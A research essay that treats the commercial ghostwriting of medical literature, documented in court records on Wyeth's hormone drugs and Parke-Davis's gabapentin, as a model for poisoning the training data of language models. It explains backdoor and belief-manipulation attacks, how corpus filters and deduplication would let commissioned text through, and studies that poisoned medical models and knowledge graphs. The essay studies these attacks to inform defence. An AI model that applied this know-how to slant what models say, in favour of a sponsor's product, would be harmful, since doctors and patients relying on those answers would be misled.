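# Commercially motivated corruption of the medical literature as a model for training data poisoning

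## Ghostwriting, selective publication and data poisoning: the terms of the comparison

Data poisoning means placing text where it will enter an AI model's training data, to change what the model does or says. Researchers have mostly studied technical questions, such as how much text an attacker needs, where to put it and whether the effect lasts. They have written less about who would want a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to repeat something false and profitable, and how those people would work.

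Drug companies are one plausible source of training data poisoning, because some of them have already done something similar to human readers. They paid for articles that appeared under other people's names, kept unfavourable trials out of the journals and commissioned reviews to carry marketing messages to doctors. Lawsuits later made many of their internal records public. *Challenging Medical Ghostwriting in US Courts* lists six well-documented American cases, including those of the painkiller rofecoxib, the antidepressant paroxetine and the hormone therapy Prempro. When it was published, courts still had the records on several other drugs under seal. Language models are now trained on the same journals and on the web pages that repeat them.

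### From drug trial to journal article

The company that pays for a drug trial, its sponsor, usually also holds the data. To publish the result, somebody drafts a manuscript, the authors submit it to a journal, and the editor asks other researchers to review it. The reviewers judge the manuscript but seldom see the data, and they may never hear of a second trial that went badly and that nobody wrote up.

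Sponsors often hire professional writers to draft papers, and this can be done honestly. *What Medical Writing Means To Me*, an essay by a writer who helped develop the Good Publication Practice guidelines for drug companies, describes how. The writer consults the named authors before starting a draft, all of them can comment on an outline, and they keep final responsibility for work that carries their names. Under the guidelines, companies should also try to publish the results of every clinical trial, an idea that met "considerable resistance" in the late 1990s.

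PLOS's *Ghostwriting Collection* defines ghostwriting as a substantial contribution to a manuscript that goes unacknowledged. The academic or doctor whose name does appear is the named author. Some sources prefer "guest author", and *A guide to applying the Good Publication Practice 3 guidelines* explains that the purpose of using a guest is often to borrow that person's reputation. Fugh-Berman (2010), in *The Haunting of Medical Journals*, points out that in the internal papers of the drug company Wyeth, "writer" means the ghostwriter and "author" means the person whose name went on the article.

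*Ghost-Managed Medicine*, a book on the industry, argues that companies as large as drug manufacturers must have structures for handling ghostwriting, which people tend to discuss as a series of isolated scandals. The central structure is the publication plan, a sponsor's schedule of which articles will carry which messages, in which journals and under whose names. A contractor called a medical communication company typically plans, drafts and places the articles. A plan covers primary publications, which report trials, and secondary ones, which in Fugh-Berman's account are later analyses and reviews of the drug and its field. Sponsors, academics, universities, journals and contractors all profit from the arrangement, according to *Challenging Medical Ghostwriting in US Courts*, so few insiders have much reason to complain.

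Selective publication does not require a ghostwriter. The sponsor publishes favourable trials or outcomes and withholds or recasts the rest. Spin is wording that makes a trial result sound better than its data show. Neither requires a false sentence. A reader could check every published article against its own data, find no error, and still have a mistaken view of the drug, because the evidence that would correct it is missing. A model trained on those articles could be misled in the same way.

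Review articles, which summarise other people's studies, suit a publication plan particularly well. Systematic reviews follow a structured method for finding and weighing studies. Narrative reviews, which *Narrative Reviews in Contemporary Medical Literature* calls the most common type of review in peer-reviewed medical journals, do not have to. Doctors rely on reviews because there are too many individual studies to read. The title of *Seventy-Five Trials and Eleven Systematic Reviews a Day* gives one measure of the volume. By a later estimate, bibliographic databases gain about 25,000 systematic reviews a year, or nearly seventy a day. *Improving the peer review of narrative literature reviews* notes that busy clinicians need current information and have little time to find it.

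Narrative reviews appeal to sponsors because they need no new data. Fugh-Berman describes reviews as crucial for promoting unproven benefits when the data are missing or unfavourable. DesignWrite, a contractor for Wyeth, told the company that research showed "high clinician reliance on journal articles for credible product information".

### How a training corpus is made

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Later training, including instruction tuning, teaches it to answer requests. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) explain that pretraining is easier to poison because developers often check the later data by hand, while a pretraining corpus runs to trillions of tokens, too many for anyone to vet in full.

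Most of that text comes from the web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes how web pages enter Dolma 3, an openly documented corpus that draws 97% of its documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A crawler downloads the pages, and extraction software keeps the main text and drops menus and boilerplate. Rule-based filters then remove pages that come from blocklisted addresses, are the wrong length, are repetitive or contain too many symbols. A language classifier keeps pages that it rates as more than 0.65 likely to be in English, and a quality classifier scores those pages against a threshold that varies by topic. None of these steps checks whether a claim is true or who paid for it, and a professionally written review article should do well at each one.

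Developers also add sources they consider good. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, but Zhang and colleagues note that it is in virtually every pretraining mixture and that developers often give it extra weight. Medicine has its own large public collections. According to *Limitations of current copyright frameworks for large language models*, PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, holds more than 30 million abstracts, and PubMed Central holds 10 million full-text articles. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* shows that these two supply most of the medical concepts in The Pile, a popular training corpus, so at least in that corpus, journals matter much more for medical questions than a random web page.

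Provenance is the record of who produced a text, who paid for it and how it changed, and even a careful developer can get it wrong. A pipeline could preserve every author's name and declaration of interest, and a ghostwritten article would still enter the training data with the wrong author and no mention of the sponsor.

Two quantities describe how much planted text gets through. The poisoning rate is the share of training tokens that comes from planted text; at 0.1%, an attacker contributes a billion tokens for every trillion. The inclusion probability is the chance that any one planted text survives into the final corpus. Graf and colleagues, who studied comments posted on other people's web pages, break it into a product:

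P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured, if injectable) × P(not filtered, if captured)

The first factor is the chance that the attacker can place text on a page, the second is the chance that crawling and extraction preserve it, and the third is the chance that it gets past the filters. For a sponsor who works through journals, the first factor is the chance that an editor accepts the article, and the other two are presumably higher.

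### Three things a poisoner might want

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd string of characters. Zhang and colleagues trained models with three backdoors. One made the model produce gibberish, another made it repeat private text from its instructions, and the third aimed to make it comply with harmful requests. Without the trigger, the model with the gibberish backdoor behaved like a clean one, so ordinary testing would probably miss the backdoor.

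Belief poisoning has no trigger. It is meant to make a model favour a claim or product in ordinary use, for anyone who asks. The examples in the same study include a preference for HP printers over Epson ones and the false statement that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. "Belief" is a loose word here, because the experimenters counted an attack as successful when the model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the chosen target than to one favouring its rival. This is a fairly low standard, since a slight preference meets it but may never change what a user reads.

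Other attackers may simply want to make a model worse. Graf and colleagues treat this general degradation as one of two broad aims. The other is to reach a model's users with particular claims, narratives or recommendations. Degradation and backdoor attacks can overlap, because an attacker can use a backdoor to make a model answer with nonsense whenever a certain phrase comes up.

The medical cases resemble belief manipulation. A company selling a drug wants every doctor who asks an everyday question to get the favourable answer. It would gain nothing from an attack that needs a secret trigger no doctor would type, or from one that makes the model produce nonsense. In Zhang and colleagues' summary of their four attacks, belief manipulation is the only one without a trigger, and they give promoting a product as its possible goal.

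### Training data and retrieval

Many AI systems now use retrieval, which means they look up documents when someone asks a question. A person can manipulate retrieval without touching the training data by publishing a page that the system will find and use. The effect can be immediate, but it depends on the page staying online and ranking well. Text in pretraining data has no effect until a developer trains a new model on it. Its influence is then hard to remove, and Graf and colleagues observe that the remedy may be to retrain from scratch.

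Marketers use the term generative engine optimisation (GEO) for attempts to change how AI systems describe or recommend a product. In principle, they can target either the web pages a system retrieves when answering or the data used to train its model. A page written to appear in today's search results may also be collected in next year's crawl for training data. The two routes still need separate evidence, because a test in which a chatbot repeats a planted web page it has just looked up doesn't show what the model learned in training.

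### Who has made the comparison, and how far it goes

Several groups of AI researchers have cast a drug company as the attacker, mostly to supply a motive. A figure in *Medical Foundation Models are Susceptible to Targeted Misinformation Attacks* (2023) shows a manipulated model falsely naming beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs, as the sole primary treatment for high blood pressure, to the benefit of their makers. The published version, *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024), adds a doctor who asks a model for the most suitable medication and gets an answer that a company has influenced. The experiment, however, directly altered about 1% of a model's weights. A company would need access to the model to do this, but would not need to corrupt the literature.

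Das, Tariq and colleagues come closer in one sentence of *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, a preprint posted on medRxiv in March 2024. They imagine a company that wants to promote one drug for every kind of pain and needs only to release "a few targeted documents" on the web. They did not test this scenario, but they did manipulate BioGPT, a small model trained on biomedical literature, in two ways. In one experiment, they trained it further on doctored answers that recommended mesna, a drug that protects the bladder during some chemotherapy, for pain after breast cancer treatment. In the other, they edited its weights. Their results do not show whether a few web documents would have had the same effect.

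*Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, by Yang, Xu and colleagues, examines an attack through the medical literature itself, in which the attacker publishes a fake paper to promote a drug. The target is a knowledge graph, a database of links between drugs, diseases and genes that software extracts from papers. Yang, Xu and colleagues added one machine-written abstract at a time to 3.8 million real papers, and 71.3% of the drug–disease pairs they tried rose from the top 1,000 to the top ten in relevance. New and rare drugs were easier to promote, which is a concern because sponsors have the most reason to promote new drugs. The 71.3% figure does not carry over to language models, because they do not store each link as a separate entry the way a knowledge graph does.

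In Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate*, Alexander Kaurov, a researcher in science and society, and the historian Naomi Oreskes describe how a ghostwritten review of the weedkiller could influence AI models. The journal retracted the review in autumn 2025, a decision that more than 60 researchers dispute, as Undark (2026) reported. Popular Wikipedia articles mention the review, many models are trained on Wikipedia, and both search engines and chatbots rely heavily on Wikipedia and the academic literature. Kaurov and Oreskes did not measure whether the review had changed any model's answers about glyphosate.

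Comerford (2025), in *We risk a deluge of AI-written ‘science’ pushing corporate interests*, begins with Wyeth and argues that AI cuts the cost of producing such material to almost nothing. As a sign of the growing volume, he cites studies that link a single factor, such as eating eggs, to a single health outcome. Databases showed an average of four such studies a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 in the first ten months of 2024. He concedes that companies were not necessarily behind them. He worries about human readers and does not discuss training data.

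The fullest version is by Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*. They go back to the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, whose famous memo declared "Doubt is our product", and find the same playbook in later cases involving pesticides and pharmaceuticals. It has five steps:

1. The company designs or funds research internally.
2. Professional writers or employees draft the manuscripts.
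3. The company recruits academic scientists to appear as named authors.
4. The papers go to top peer-reviewed journals, for credibility and reach.
5. The company conceals its part throughout.

Gyevnár and colleagues argue that doing all this once required an organisation with vast resources, and that generative AI has removed the expense. Their own attack omits most of the list. The attacker alters a public dataset, adds a misleading description and uploads it where AI research agents will find it. In their tests, agents drew the false conclusion without caveats in about half of runs. Honest scientists who publish such results then unknowingly serve as the named authors. The attack works through retrieval, and Gyevnár and colleagues state that it does not poison the model through its training data. Others would still have to establish that the older methods extend to pretraining. The claim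 about expense is easier to check, because the court records include prices.

The comparison can be stated as a testable claim that someone with a financial interest in changing what models say about a product would work much as the drug sponsors did. They would follow a budget and a schedule, use contractors and respected names, and rely more on selection and slant than on fabrication. The claim would be weakened if such articles had no effect on a model, or if a cheaper method made the whole process unnecessary. Steps three and four seem especially doubtful, because a professor's name and a good journal serve to persuade editors and doctors, and a web crawler can collect text without either. A journal article may still be more likely to enter a medical corpus, however.

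The sponsors in the court records were trying to influence doctors and regulators. The records are good evidence of what a commercial actor does when it has years to change professional opinion, but they are not evidence that any company has attacked a model. The old articles also don't count as data poisoning when they appear in a training corpus, because the people who commissioned a hormone therapy review in 1998 were not trying to influence a language model. Any effect those articles have on models today is accidental. A sponsor who wanted that effect could choose the wording, the outlets and the number of copies specifically to influence a model.

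## Court documents: how Wyeth's hormone therapy articles were planned and written

The fullest public record of a publication plan in use concerns Wyeth's hormone drugs for menopause. American doctors began prescribing the older drug, Premarin, a mixture of oestrogens, in 1942. Fugh-Berman recounts that sales dropped after 1975, when researchers linked oestrogen to an eightfold rise in cancer of the womb lining. Doctors later added a second hormone, a progestin, to counter that risk, and Prempro, approved in 1995, combined the two. Both drugs relieve hot flashes, but through the 1990s promoters also credited hormone therapy with preventing heart disease, osteoporosis, Alzheimer's disease and tooth loss, which made almost any woman past menopause a possible customer. Sales reached nearly $2 billion in 2001, according to the Star-Bulletin's *Ghostwriters paid by Wyeth aided its drugs* (2009).

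Two randomised trials undercut the wider claims. In the 1998 HERS trial, hormones did not prevent further heart trouble in women who already had heart disease. In 2002 the investigators of the Women's Health Initiative (WHI), a much larger study of healthy women, stopped their test of combined therapy early because the therapy was doing harm. Women taking it had more breast cancer and strokes, and were not protected against heart disease.

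More than 14,000 plaintiffs brought claims over breast cancer in women who had taken Prempro. One of their lawyers, James Szaller of Cleveland, spent four years going through the internal papers on ghostwriting. *PLoS Medicine* and The New York Times then asked the court to release them. Judge William Wilson agreed on 24 July 2009, and about 1,500 documents went online in PLOS's *Wyeth Ghostwriting Archive*. Fugh-Berman's 2010 article was the first academic analysis of them.

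### The timetable and the price list

In August 1996 the contractor DesignWrite sent a 50-page proposal to a senior product manager at Wyeth. Extracts appear in a blog post by Fugh-Berman (2009), *Ghostwriting 101*, along with DesignWrite's account of the order of work. It would choose the journal, write the manuscript, and then recruit "a suitable well-recognized expert to lend his/her name" as author. A typical article went through these steps:

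1. DesignWrite prepares an outline (2 weeks).
2. Wyeth reviews the outline (2 weeks).
3. DesignWrite writes a first draft (4 to 8 weeks).
4. Wyeth reviews the draft (2 weeks).
5. DesignWrite works in Wyeth's comments (2 to 3 weeks).
6. The named author reviews this second draft (2 weeks).
7. DesignWrite works in the author's comments (2 weeks).
8. DesignWrite helps to submit the paper to the journal (2 weeks).
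9. When the journal's reviewers reply, DesignWrite answers them and resubmits (2 weeks).

On this timetable, the named author first reviews the article after 12 to 17 weeks, when Wyeth has already reviewed it twice. In practice, some authors saw an outline earlier. DesignWrite promised to restyle a rejected paper for another journal within ten working days.

In 1996 DesignWrite charged $20,000 to write a review article, and it later charged $25,000. In 1997 it took on 20 reviews, worth $400,000 at the 1996 price. By 2003 it was charging $10,000 to edit a manuscript that someone else had written. Fugh-Berman found no evidence that anyone paid the named authors for their part.

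In a proposal for further work, DesignWrite said it had produced "over 50 peer-reviewed publications" and more than 50 abstracts and posters for Wyeth between 1997 and 2003. These figures were partly a sales pitch, and they do not separate ghostwritten papers from others. The Star-Bulletin reported, from the court documents, that ghostwriters had played a major role in 26 papers published in 18 journals between 1998 and 2005.

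Even 50 articles at $25,000 each would have cost $1.25 million over seven years, less than a thousandth of the drugs' sales in 2001 alone. These prices suggest that the writing did not require the vast resources that Gyevnár and colleagues argue such a campaign once needed. A much smaller company could have afforded a few reviews, though it would have had more trouble matching Wyeth's trial data, sales force and contacts among professors.

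Wyeth's marketing department held monthly meetings to discuss publication strategy and draft outlines. The 1997 plan called for articles that would "define the serious nature of menopause-related illness" and present hormones as a treatment for several disorders at once. In a proposal from the same year, DesignWrite admitted that hormone therapy "continues to be a drug in search of a disease". By 2002 Wyeth's management was asking for at least one positive study a month.

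Journals also offered a legal advantage. In the United States, a company may not promote a drug for uses the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved, but the agency did not treat journal articles as promotion. Wyeth could therefore use a review article, but not an advertisement, to suggest that Prempro might prevent dementia.

### Writers, authors and reviewers

The University of California, San Francisco, now keeps the court documents in a searchable archive. Klausner's announcement of the collection, *DIDA*, highlights the documents behind one article, on hormones and the lining of blood vessels. In August 2000 DesignWrite hired a freelance writer, Stephen Gutkin, to produce the manuscript. By late September it had approached a professor, Kwang Kon Koh, but he had not yet confirmed. In October a DesignWrite editor told Gutkin that "anything that doesn't bolster the main message"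 could be cut, but that Koh's own additions would probably have to stay. The following April Koh suggested listing Karen Mittleman, a DesignWrite employee, as co-author. The published article, which appeared in 2003, thanked Mittleman for "editorial assistance" and did not mention Gutkin.

DesignWrite wrote a 14-page outline for an article on treatments for hot flashes, with the author marked "TBD" (to be decided). In July 2003 it sent the outline to Gloria Bachmann, a professor of obstetrics and gynaecology, who replied that it was excellent. She made one correction to the first draft, and a text nearly identical to that draft appeared under her name in 2005. Bachmann told the reporter that her emails leave out what she contributed by telephone and in meetings, and that the article reflects her own view.

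Sometimes a manuscript was ready before anyone had found an author for it. *Ghostwriting* (2009), an editorial in *PLoS Medicine*, quotes a DesignWrite writer who thanked colleagues for approving a set of manuscripts on Totelle, another Wyeth hormone product. The writer said one of the manuscripts could not go forward because there was still no word on its authors.

Other academics resisted. Sandra Leiblum, a co-author on a review of hormones and sexuality, asked whether she would be "more of an 'editor' rather than the major writer". She complained that the outline contained many factual errors and overemphasized hormones relative to relationships, and she agreed to be an author only after DesignWrite had made her many changes. Another academic sent his manuscript to a journal without waiting for approval, and DesignWrite tried to get its own revisions back in. Fugh-Berman found that, in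 general, authors could make changes as long as the marketing messages remained. When one author asked to shorten a paper on bone loss for a practical audience, those at a planning meeting agreed, as long as the paper still presented hormones as the most cost-effective way to prevent early bone loss.

DesignWrite also replied to the journals' reviewers. One reviewer objected to a phrase about the "absence of a definitive causal relationship" between oestrogen and breast cancer. The ghostwriter answered that changing it was "not justified" because the interpretation was well documented. An editor who received that letter would naturally have taken it for the professor's scientific judgement.

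In 1999 Gerald Burr of Wyeth explained to a colleague how to reuse commissioned papers. He wrote that they couldn't just put a new name on a published article, but they could "plagiarize the way we did when we wrote papers in college". He advised having new authors start from the ghostwriter's version, because Wyeth owned that draft, and modify it under their own names. He supplied five drafts. Several papers produced this way could look like separate opinions in a training corpus, and software that removes only exact copies would keep them all.

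### The Eden paper, from meeting to print

In one paper on progestins and breast cancer, a planned message became a printed sentence. *Researcher who regretted ghost-written HRT review has more regrets* (Center for Health Journalism, 2010) reports that around 2000 Wyeth was preparing to launch a new pill containing a progestin. At a planning meeting on 15 June 2000, someone proposed the Australian hormone researcher John Eden as author of a paper "questioning the role of progestins as a causative factor" in breast cancer. In a letter to the company, US senator Grassley (2008) listed five Wyeth employees who attended. One of them later confirmed in testimony that all the Wyeth staff there came from marketing, which she called "unusual".

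The ghostwriter's assignment form listed points to cover, including "why progestins may not be responsible" for breast cancer in hormone users. Wyeth supplied the title. DesignWrite paid a freelance writer $3,000 for an 11-page "outline", which the marketing department reviewed before Eden received it. *Archives of Internal Medicine* rejected the finished paper. The *American Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology* accepted it after its editors asked for a discussion of the WHI trial. According to the Center for Health Journalism's *Use DIDA to dive deep into ghostwritten medical papers* (2009), a DesignWrite editor then offered to add a sentence on the trial to the abstract and another to the conclusion, using material that Eden had sent.

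The article appeared in May 2003 as the Editors' Choice of its issue. It describes the results of population studies as "inconsistent" and adds that studies of mechanism "have not provided a physiologic foundation to implicate progestin". These statements are close to what was ordered at the meeting three years earlier. Between the meeting and publication, the largest trial ever run on the question had found more breast cancer in women taking oestrogen with a progestin.

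Eden denies that the paper was ghostwritten. He accepts that he had editorial help, but says that the paper was based on his own research, that he controlled it, and that Wyeth neither influenced nor paid him. The journal investigated and told him in 2010 that it was satisfied. The Center for Health Journalism, which reported the decision, had not seen the evidence behind it. Even if the opinions in the paper were Eden's own, the documents seem to describe ghostwriting.

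Still, Eden may well be right that nobody changed his mind. His earlier research had suggested that high doses of progestin helped women with breast cancer, so Wyeth could find a researcher already inclined to its view and offer him "knowledgeable and gifted writers". Bachmann's account of her own article is similar. A sponsor that works this way does not have to bribe or deceive its named authors, who will sincerely defend the article if questioned.

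### A supplement for 128,000 doctors

A journal supplement is a separately bound issue that carries the journal's name, often with sponsor funding and little or no peer review. DesignWrite told Wyeth that supplements allow a company "to better tailor your marketing message". In April 2001 the two companies held an "Expert Forum" on breast health in Philadelphia to produce material for one. They invited the speakers, assigned their topics and gave them a reading packet. DesignWrite drafted articles from the speakers' slides and submitted them to *Women's Health in Primary Care*. When two reviewers sent comments, DesignWrite asked Wyeth's marketing department for suggestions. One reviewer later became the named author of an article ghostwritten for Wyeth.

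Fugh-Berman set the planned messages beside the printed text, and the match is often close:

| Item in the supplement | Planned message | Printed text |
|---|---|---|
| Article on studies of breast cancer risk | Results "are not consistent or uniform" | Recent studies "continue the pattern of inconsistency" |
| Article on breast cancer survivors | Oestrogen "does not appear to increase risk of recurrence" | Therapy "does not negatively affect breast cancer recurrence or survival" |
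| Handout for patients | "Many studies do not show an increased risk" | "Most of these studies found no increased risk" |

In the handout, "many" became "most". The printed article on breast cancer survivors does attribute its claim to observational studies. Such studies cannot prove it, because women who choose hormones after breast cancer may differ from those who avoid them.

Wyeth paid $413,140.60 for the meeting, the supplement and its accreditation as continuing education. The supplement went to 128,000 physicians, at about $3.23 each, and Wyeth bought another 1,500 copies for its sales force. Doctors could take a test on the contents. Fugh-Berman concluded from the text that the expected answer to one question was that hormone use is associated with fewer deaths from all causes. The supplement acknowledged an "unrestricted educational grant" from Wyeth but did not mention DesignWrite,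 which received $25,000 per article.

### Hedged sentences and fixed conclusions

Most of the printed sentences in Fugh-Berman's tables are cautious: evidence "suggests", a risk "remains controversial", and a potential benefit "deserves increased attention". Many could carry a citation to a real study. The slant came from applying different standards to different results. A 1998 review found that the population studies on breast cancer "fail to provide definitive evidence" of harm. A 2000 review found "remarkable consistency" in the population studies on heart disease and cited this as support for a benefit. Both conclusions suited Wyeth. Someone who read only one of the articles would have had no reason to notice the double standard.

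An internal document instructed the publications team on one slide to "identify data gaps" and elsewhere advised filling them with review papers. The results included articles on Parkinson's disease, failing eyesight and wrinkles. Oestrogen had not been shown to treat Alzheimer's disease, and a 2002 review presented this as suggesting that women should start taking it as early as possible after menopause, before any symptoms.

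Articles criticised trials whose results were unfavourable to the drug. Koh's paper listed "methodological pitfalls" in HERS, including too few participants for a firm result, and concluded that only larger randomised trials could resolve the controversy. It appeared in 2003, after the WHI had already reported its results. The 2003 publication plan shifted to benefits that the WHI had done less to discredit, such as better skin, sexual health and quality of life.

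How the articles treated competing drugs depended on Wyeth's own product plans. Raloxifene, a rival osteoporosis drug, belongs to a class called SERMs. DesignWrite planned to suggest that it could worsen hot flashes and that its long-term effects were unknown, and a 1999 review carried that message. After Wyeth began developing its own SERM, the planners switched to suggesting that future SERMs might be better. In 2001 another review, with the same first author, described the next generation as "eagerly anticipated". Meanwhile, the planners presented Premarin's benefits as unique and its risks as common to all hormone products.

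Wyeth also seems to have wanted some results left out. According to a 2003 email, the marketing team wanted to keep data on metabolic effects out of the main paper on a new combination, because the data would make the paper "unusable for promotional purposes".

Fugh-Berman, McDonald and colleagues (2011), in *Promotional Tone in Reviews of Menopausal Hormone Therapy*, tried to measure how accurate promotional writing can be. They took 50 articles on hormone therapy from the four years after the WHI, all by the ten most prolific authors on the subject. Three graduate students, who did not know who had written the articles, judged 86% scientifically accurate and 64% promotional, so at least half were both. Authors who had taken money from hormone manufacturers wrote 30 of the 32 promotional articles.

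However, the test of accuracy was lenient, since an article passed if it did not deny the breast cancer risk and acknowledged that hormones had not protected the heart. The readers judged tone by personal criteria, and the study did not establish that anyone had ghostwritten the articles. Still, it suggests that a filter for false statements in training data would let through a good deal of promotion.

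### How far the documents can be trusted

Fugh-Berman discloses that she was a paid expert witness for the plaintiffs and states that nobody paid her to research or write the 2010 article. For the supplement, she took the proof of ghostwriting from an unpublished manuscript by Szaller, who represented women suing Wyeth. Readers can check the underlying documents, but lawyers looking for misconduct chose them from a much larger set. Callaway reported in *Questions over ghostwriting in drug industry* (2010) that many thousands more remained under seal. The *PLoS Medicine* editors cautioned that not every paper in the archive was ghostwritten.

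Wyeth's spokesman called the articles scientifically sound and pointed out that outside experts had reviewed them for the journals. The president of DesignWrite said the company took part only in publications whose scientific validity it fully trusted. In 2006 Wyeth adopted a policy requiring authors to join early and articles to acknowledge its funding and writers. By August 2009, 23 of the 31 cases set for trial had ended in Wyeth's favour, though they concerned whether the drugs had injured particular women.

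The documents are strongest as evidence of intentions and procedure, because people wrote them for colleagues and did not expect them to be published. They are much weaker evidence of the articles' effects. Fugh-Berman thinks the articles "almost certainly" helped to spread hormone use among women with no medical need for it, but nobody has separated their influence from that of sales visits, advertising and doctors' existing beliefs. The documents also cover only one company's campaign, so they are not evidence of how common such campaigns were.

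### What became of the claims

After the WHI, American labels for hormone therapy carried a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia. The FDA (2025) asked manufacturers on 10 November to remove those statements from the box. It pointed out that the women in the WHI were 63 on average, while most women who seek treatment for hot flashes are between 45 and 55. For systemic products, such as pills and most patches, the warnings about heart disease and breast cancer stay elsewhere on the label. The dementia warning is removed entirely. The FDA approved the first six revised labels in February 2026 and three more, for oestrogen patches, on 30 October, according to EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026).

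Readers in the 2011 study had listed a version of the argument about age, that the WHI tested the wrong women, among the recurring themes of promotional articles. In *FDA's Hormone Decision Rewrites Science and Misleads the Public* (2025), PharmedOut, the project that Fugh-Berman directs, accuses the agency of echoing language that drug marketers once crafted. Fugh-Berman is a party to this dispute as well as an expert on it, and NHPR's *Warning labels on menopause treatments 'scare women', doctors tell FDA* (2025) mentions her paid court work alongside her criticism. But marketers' use of the argument does not make it unsound, and the age difference is real. Iuhas, Marinescu and colleagues (2026), in *From Established Care to Precision Menopause Medicine*, describe the new labels as a change in how regulators communicate risk that is not based on new randomised evidence. They consider the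 balance of benefit and risk generally favourable for healthy women with symptoms who are under 60 or within ten years of menopause.

Later research supports some of Wyeth's messages better than others. Bachmann's article called hormones the "gold standard" for hot flashes, and Iuhas and colleagues still rate them the most effective treatment. The message that hormones prevent heart disease was wrong, since hormone therapy is not recommended for that purpose. It is less clear that the drugs harm younger users' hearts. Swain (2026), in *Contemporary hormone therapy does not worsen cardiovascular risk*, reports a long-term study that found no extra heart attacks, strokes, clots or deaths among women aged 45 to 59.

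Whether the reassurance about breast cancer was right depends on the product. *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial* reports that, over the long term, women who took oestrogen alone developed invasive breast cancer at 0.79 times the rate of women on placebo, and women who took it with a progestin at 1.28 times the rate. So the reassurance may have been right for Premarin alone, which suits women who have had a hysterectomy, but was wrong for Prempro. The lower risk in trials of oestrogen alone is also in some doubt. *Type and timing of menopausal hormone therapy and breast cancer risk*, a worldwide analysis from 2019, suggests that starting the hormone well after menopause may not have the same effect as starting it around menopause, or that the apparent protection may have arisen mainly by chance.

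The Eden paper's message held up worst. Women on placebo had similar rates of breast cancer in the two WHI trials, so the difference in outcome points mainly to the progestin, whose role the paper was planned to question. The supplement's reassurance to breast cancer survivors has not held up either. According to *Menopausal hormone therapy for breast cancer patients*, doctors do not normally recommend oestrogen after breast cancer, because it can raise the risk of relapse and death in women whose tumours were sensitive to the hormone.

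Wyeth chose all these messages before the evidence was in, and the ones that turned out right went through the same process as the ones that turned out wrong. A commissioned article's claims may therefore be true, but that does not make the article independent. Checking claims against official guidance would also give anyone cleaning a training corpus different answers at different times, since a sentence playing down the risks for a woman of 52 would have contradicted the official warning in 2010 and might agree with the label in 2026. The sponsor's name would be useful in both years, because it would show that 26 papers in 18 journals were not 26 independent opinions.

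## Court documents on other drugs: methods, profits and penalties

Other drug companies used methods similar to Wyeth's. Lawsuits exposed their internal papers too, and researchers have closely studied three sets, on the epilepsy drug gabapentin, the painkiller rofecoxib and the antidepressant sertraline. All three companies relied on hired writers and academics' names, but they wanted the articles for different reasons and hid different things.

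### Gabapentin: publishing instead of seeking approval

In 1993 the FDA approved gabapentin, which the drug company Parke-Davis sold as Neurontin, as an add-on treatment for epilepsy in adults, a small market. Doctors could also prescribe the drug "off-label", for other uses, but Parke-Davis, like Wyeth, could not legally promote those uses. David Franklin, a former employee, sued in 1996, alleging that the company promoted them anyway. By the end of the decade, off-label uses accounted for nearly nine in ten prescriptions, according to Tokar's *Drug company documents, now on web, reveal hidden marketing campaign* (2006).

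*Narrative review: the promotion of gabapentin* (Steinman, Bero and colleagues, 2006) analysed documents from Franklin's case, most of them dating from 1994 to 1998. They totalled about 8,000 pages, according to HealthDay's *Review details drug companies reach*. Consumers and health insurers later brought a fraud suit against Pfizer, which had acquired Parke-Davis in 2000, and their case uncovered many more documents. *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases* (Vedula, Goldman and colleagues, 2012) examined over 20,000 pages and traced 20 trials of off-label uses, 12 of which were published.

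Before running trials for a new use, the company drew up a "marketing assessment" that compared two options. Under an "indication strategy", it would seek FDA approval. Under a "publication strategy", it would run trials, publish the results if they were positive, and use the articles to persuade doctors to prescribe without approval. The assessments for migraine, bipolar disorder and nerve pain all recommended publication. For migraine, the planners reasoned in 1996 that the patent would be close to expiring by the time they could apply for approval. Vedula and colleagues distinguish this strategy from an ordinary publication plan, which may only schedule articles about trials that a company would have run anyway.

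*The Stealth Marketing of Neurontin* (2006), a blog post that quotes Steinman and colleagues at length, reports that Parke-Davis paid contractors between $13,375 and $18,000 per article, including $1,000 for the doctor or pharmacist who signed it. One contractor proposed a series of twelve articles, each with a topic, a title, a target journal and a list of possible authors for Parke-Davis to choose from. At $18,000 each, the series would have cost $216,000. The company wanted the authors to prepare the articles for this series themselves. In another case, a contractor offered an author help with finding cases, analysing data, writing "or whatever he needs".

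Steinman and colleagues matched seven published articles to payments from a contractor, and six of the articles did not acknowledge the author's fee. McHenry (2010) notes in *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* that four of the seven reached favourable conclusions and three were neutral. So payment did not guarantee praise, but even a neutral article drew doctors' attention to a use that the company could not legally advertise.

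Parke-Davis also ran a trial, STEPS, partly as marketing. More than 700 doctors enrolled an average of three epilepsy patients each, at $300 a patient, and raised the dose until the seizures stopped or the patient reached twice the approved maximum. The trial had no comparison group. In internal documents, the planners described its purpose as teaching doctors to use higher doses and counted a larger market share among the signs of success. Payments for patients would have come to roughly $630,000, the price of 35 articles. The trial produced two articles, both generally supportive of the drug, according to Psychiatric News' *When Drug Marketing Masqueraded as Scientific Study*.

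Marketing staff had a say in when bad results were published. By February 2000 the company knew that a study of gabapentin for nerve pain caused by diabetes had failed on its main measure. Employees wanted to hold it back until they knew when two more favourable studies would come out. A senior marketing manager wrote that their side was "not interested at all in having this paper published because it is negative". The same manager then suggested publishing at the end of 2004, in time for the launch of the company's next drug, pregabalin, presumably because bad news about gabapentin would help the new product.

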